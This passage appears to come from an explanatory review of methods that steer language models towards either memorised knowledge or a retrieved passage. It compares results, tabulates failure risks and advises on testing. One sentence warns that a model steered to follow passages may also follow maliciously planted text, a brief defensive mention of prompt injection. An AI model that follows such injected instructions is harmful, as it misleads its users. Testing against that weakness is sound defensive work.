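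The prompt may also explain part of the asymmetry. It instructed the models to copy the exact answer from the context if it was there, so steering towards recall had to overcome that instruction. PH3, which Jin and colleagues tested without such an instruction, raised memory use by 44.0 points and passage use by 38.5. Yu and colleagues also found recall harder to promote, but PH3's results suggest that this depends on the method and the prompt. Farahani and colleagues tested only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and both kinds of steering were much weaker in the smallest.

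### What to check before using it

These interventions make a model use one source more often, whether or not that source is correct. *Memory vs. Context?* gives an example of outdated knowledge: Argentina's men's football team held the World Cup from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with older training data needs a passage to answer correctly, and steering it towards memory would make it answer "Argentina" again. The table shows how each kind of steering can fail.

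| What the passage does | Example | Risk of steering to the passage | Risk of steering to memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects memory | Spain won the 2026 final | Low | The model answers "Argentina" |
| Makes a false claim | Tyson was a firefighter | The model answers "firefighter" | Low if the model knows the truth |
| Lacks the answer | A text about Tyson's childhood home | The model copies an unrelated word | Low if the model knows the answer |
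| Supplies half the answer | A company has moved to Lyon; which country is it in now? | The model answers "Lyon" | The model names the old country |

A test set should contain all four cases, in roughly the proportions that the retrieval system produces. Jin and colleagues' test on Natural Questions guaranteed at least one relevant passage, so it can't show what PH3 does when retrieval fails. Someone who steers a model towards the passage should also test it on deliberately planted text, because a model that follows passages more closely may also follow malicious ones.

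Side effects can appear even when memory and the passage do not conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests without a conflict, PH3 lowered Gemma's accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2%, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on book authors. The losses in the Llama models were much smaller, so each model needs its own test. Jin and colleagues warn that pruning may harm other abilities. Unrelated tasks and longer answers are worth testing because a short-answer score can miss damage. With $\alpha = \pm 100$, Farahani and colleagues often got high F1 scores from text that had otherwise collapsed.

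A plain instruction should be the baseline, since it takes almost no extra computation and sometimes works as well. JuICE and CAD both run the model twice, and JuICE also needs memory for the saved outputs.

Steering is hardest when a question needs both memory and the passage. In the Lyon example, the model has to take the city from the passage and recall that Lyon is in France. Removing context heads could prevent the first step, and removing memory heads could prevent the second. A wrong country alone doesn't show which step failed, so a user would have to check the city and the country separately. Jin and colleagues leave reasoning with both sources to future work, and Li and colleagues do the same for passages that are only partly irrelevant.
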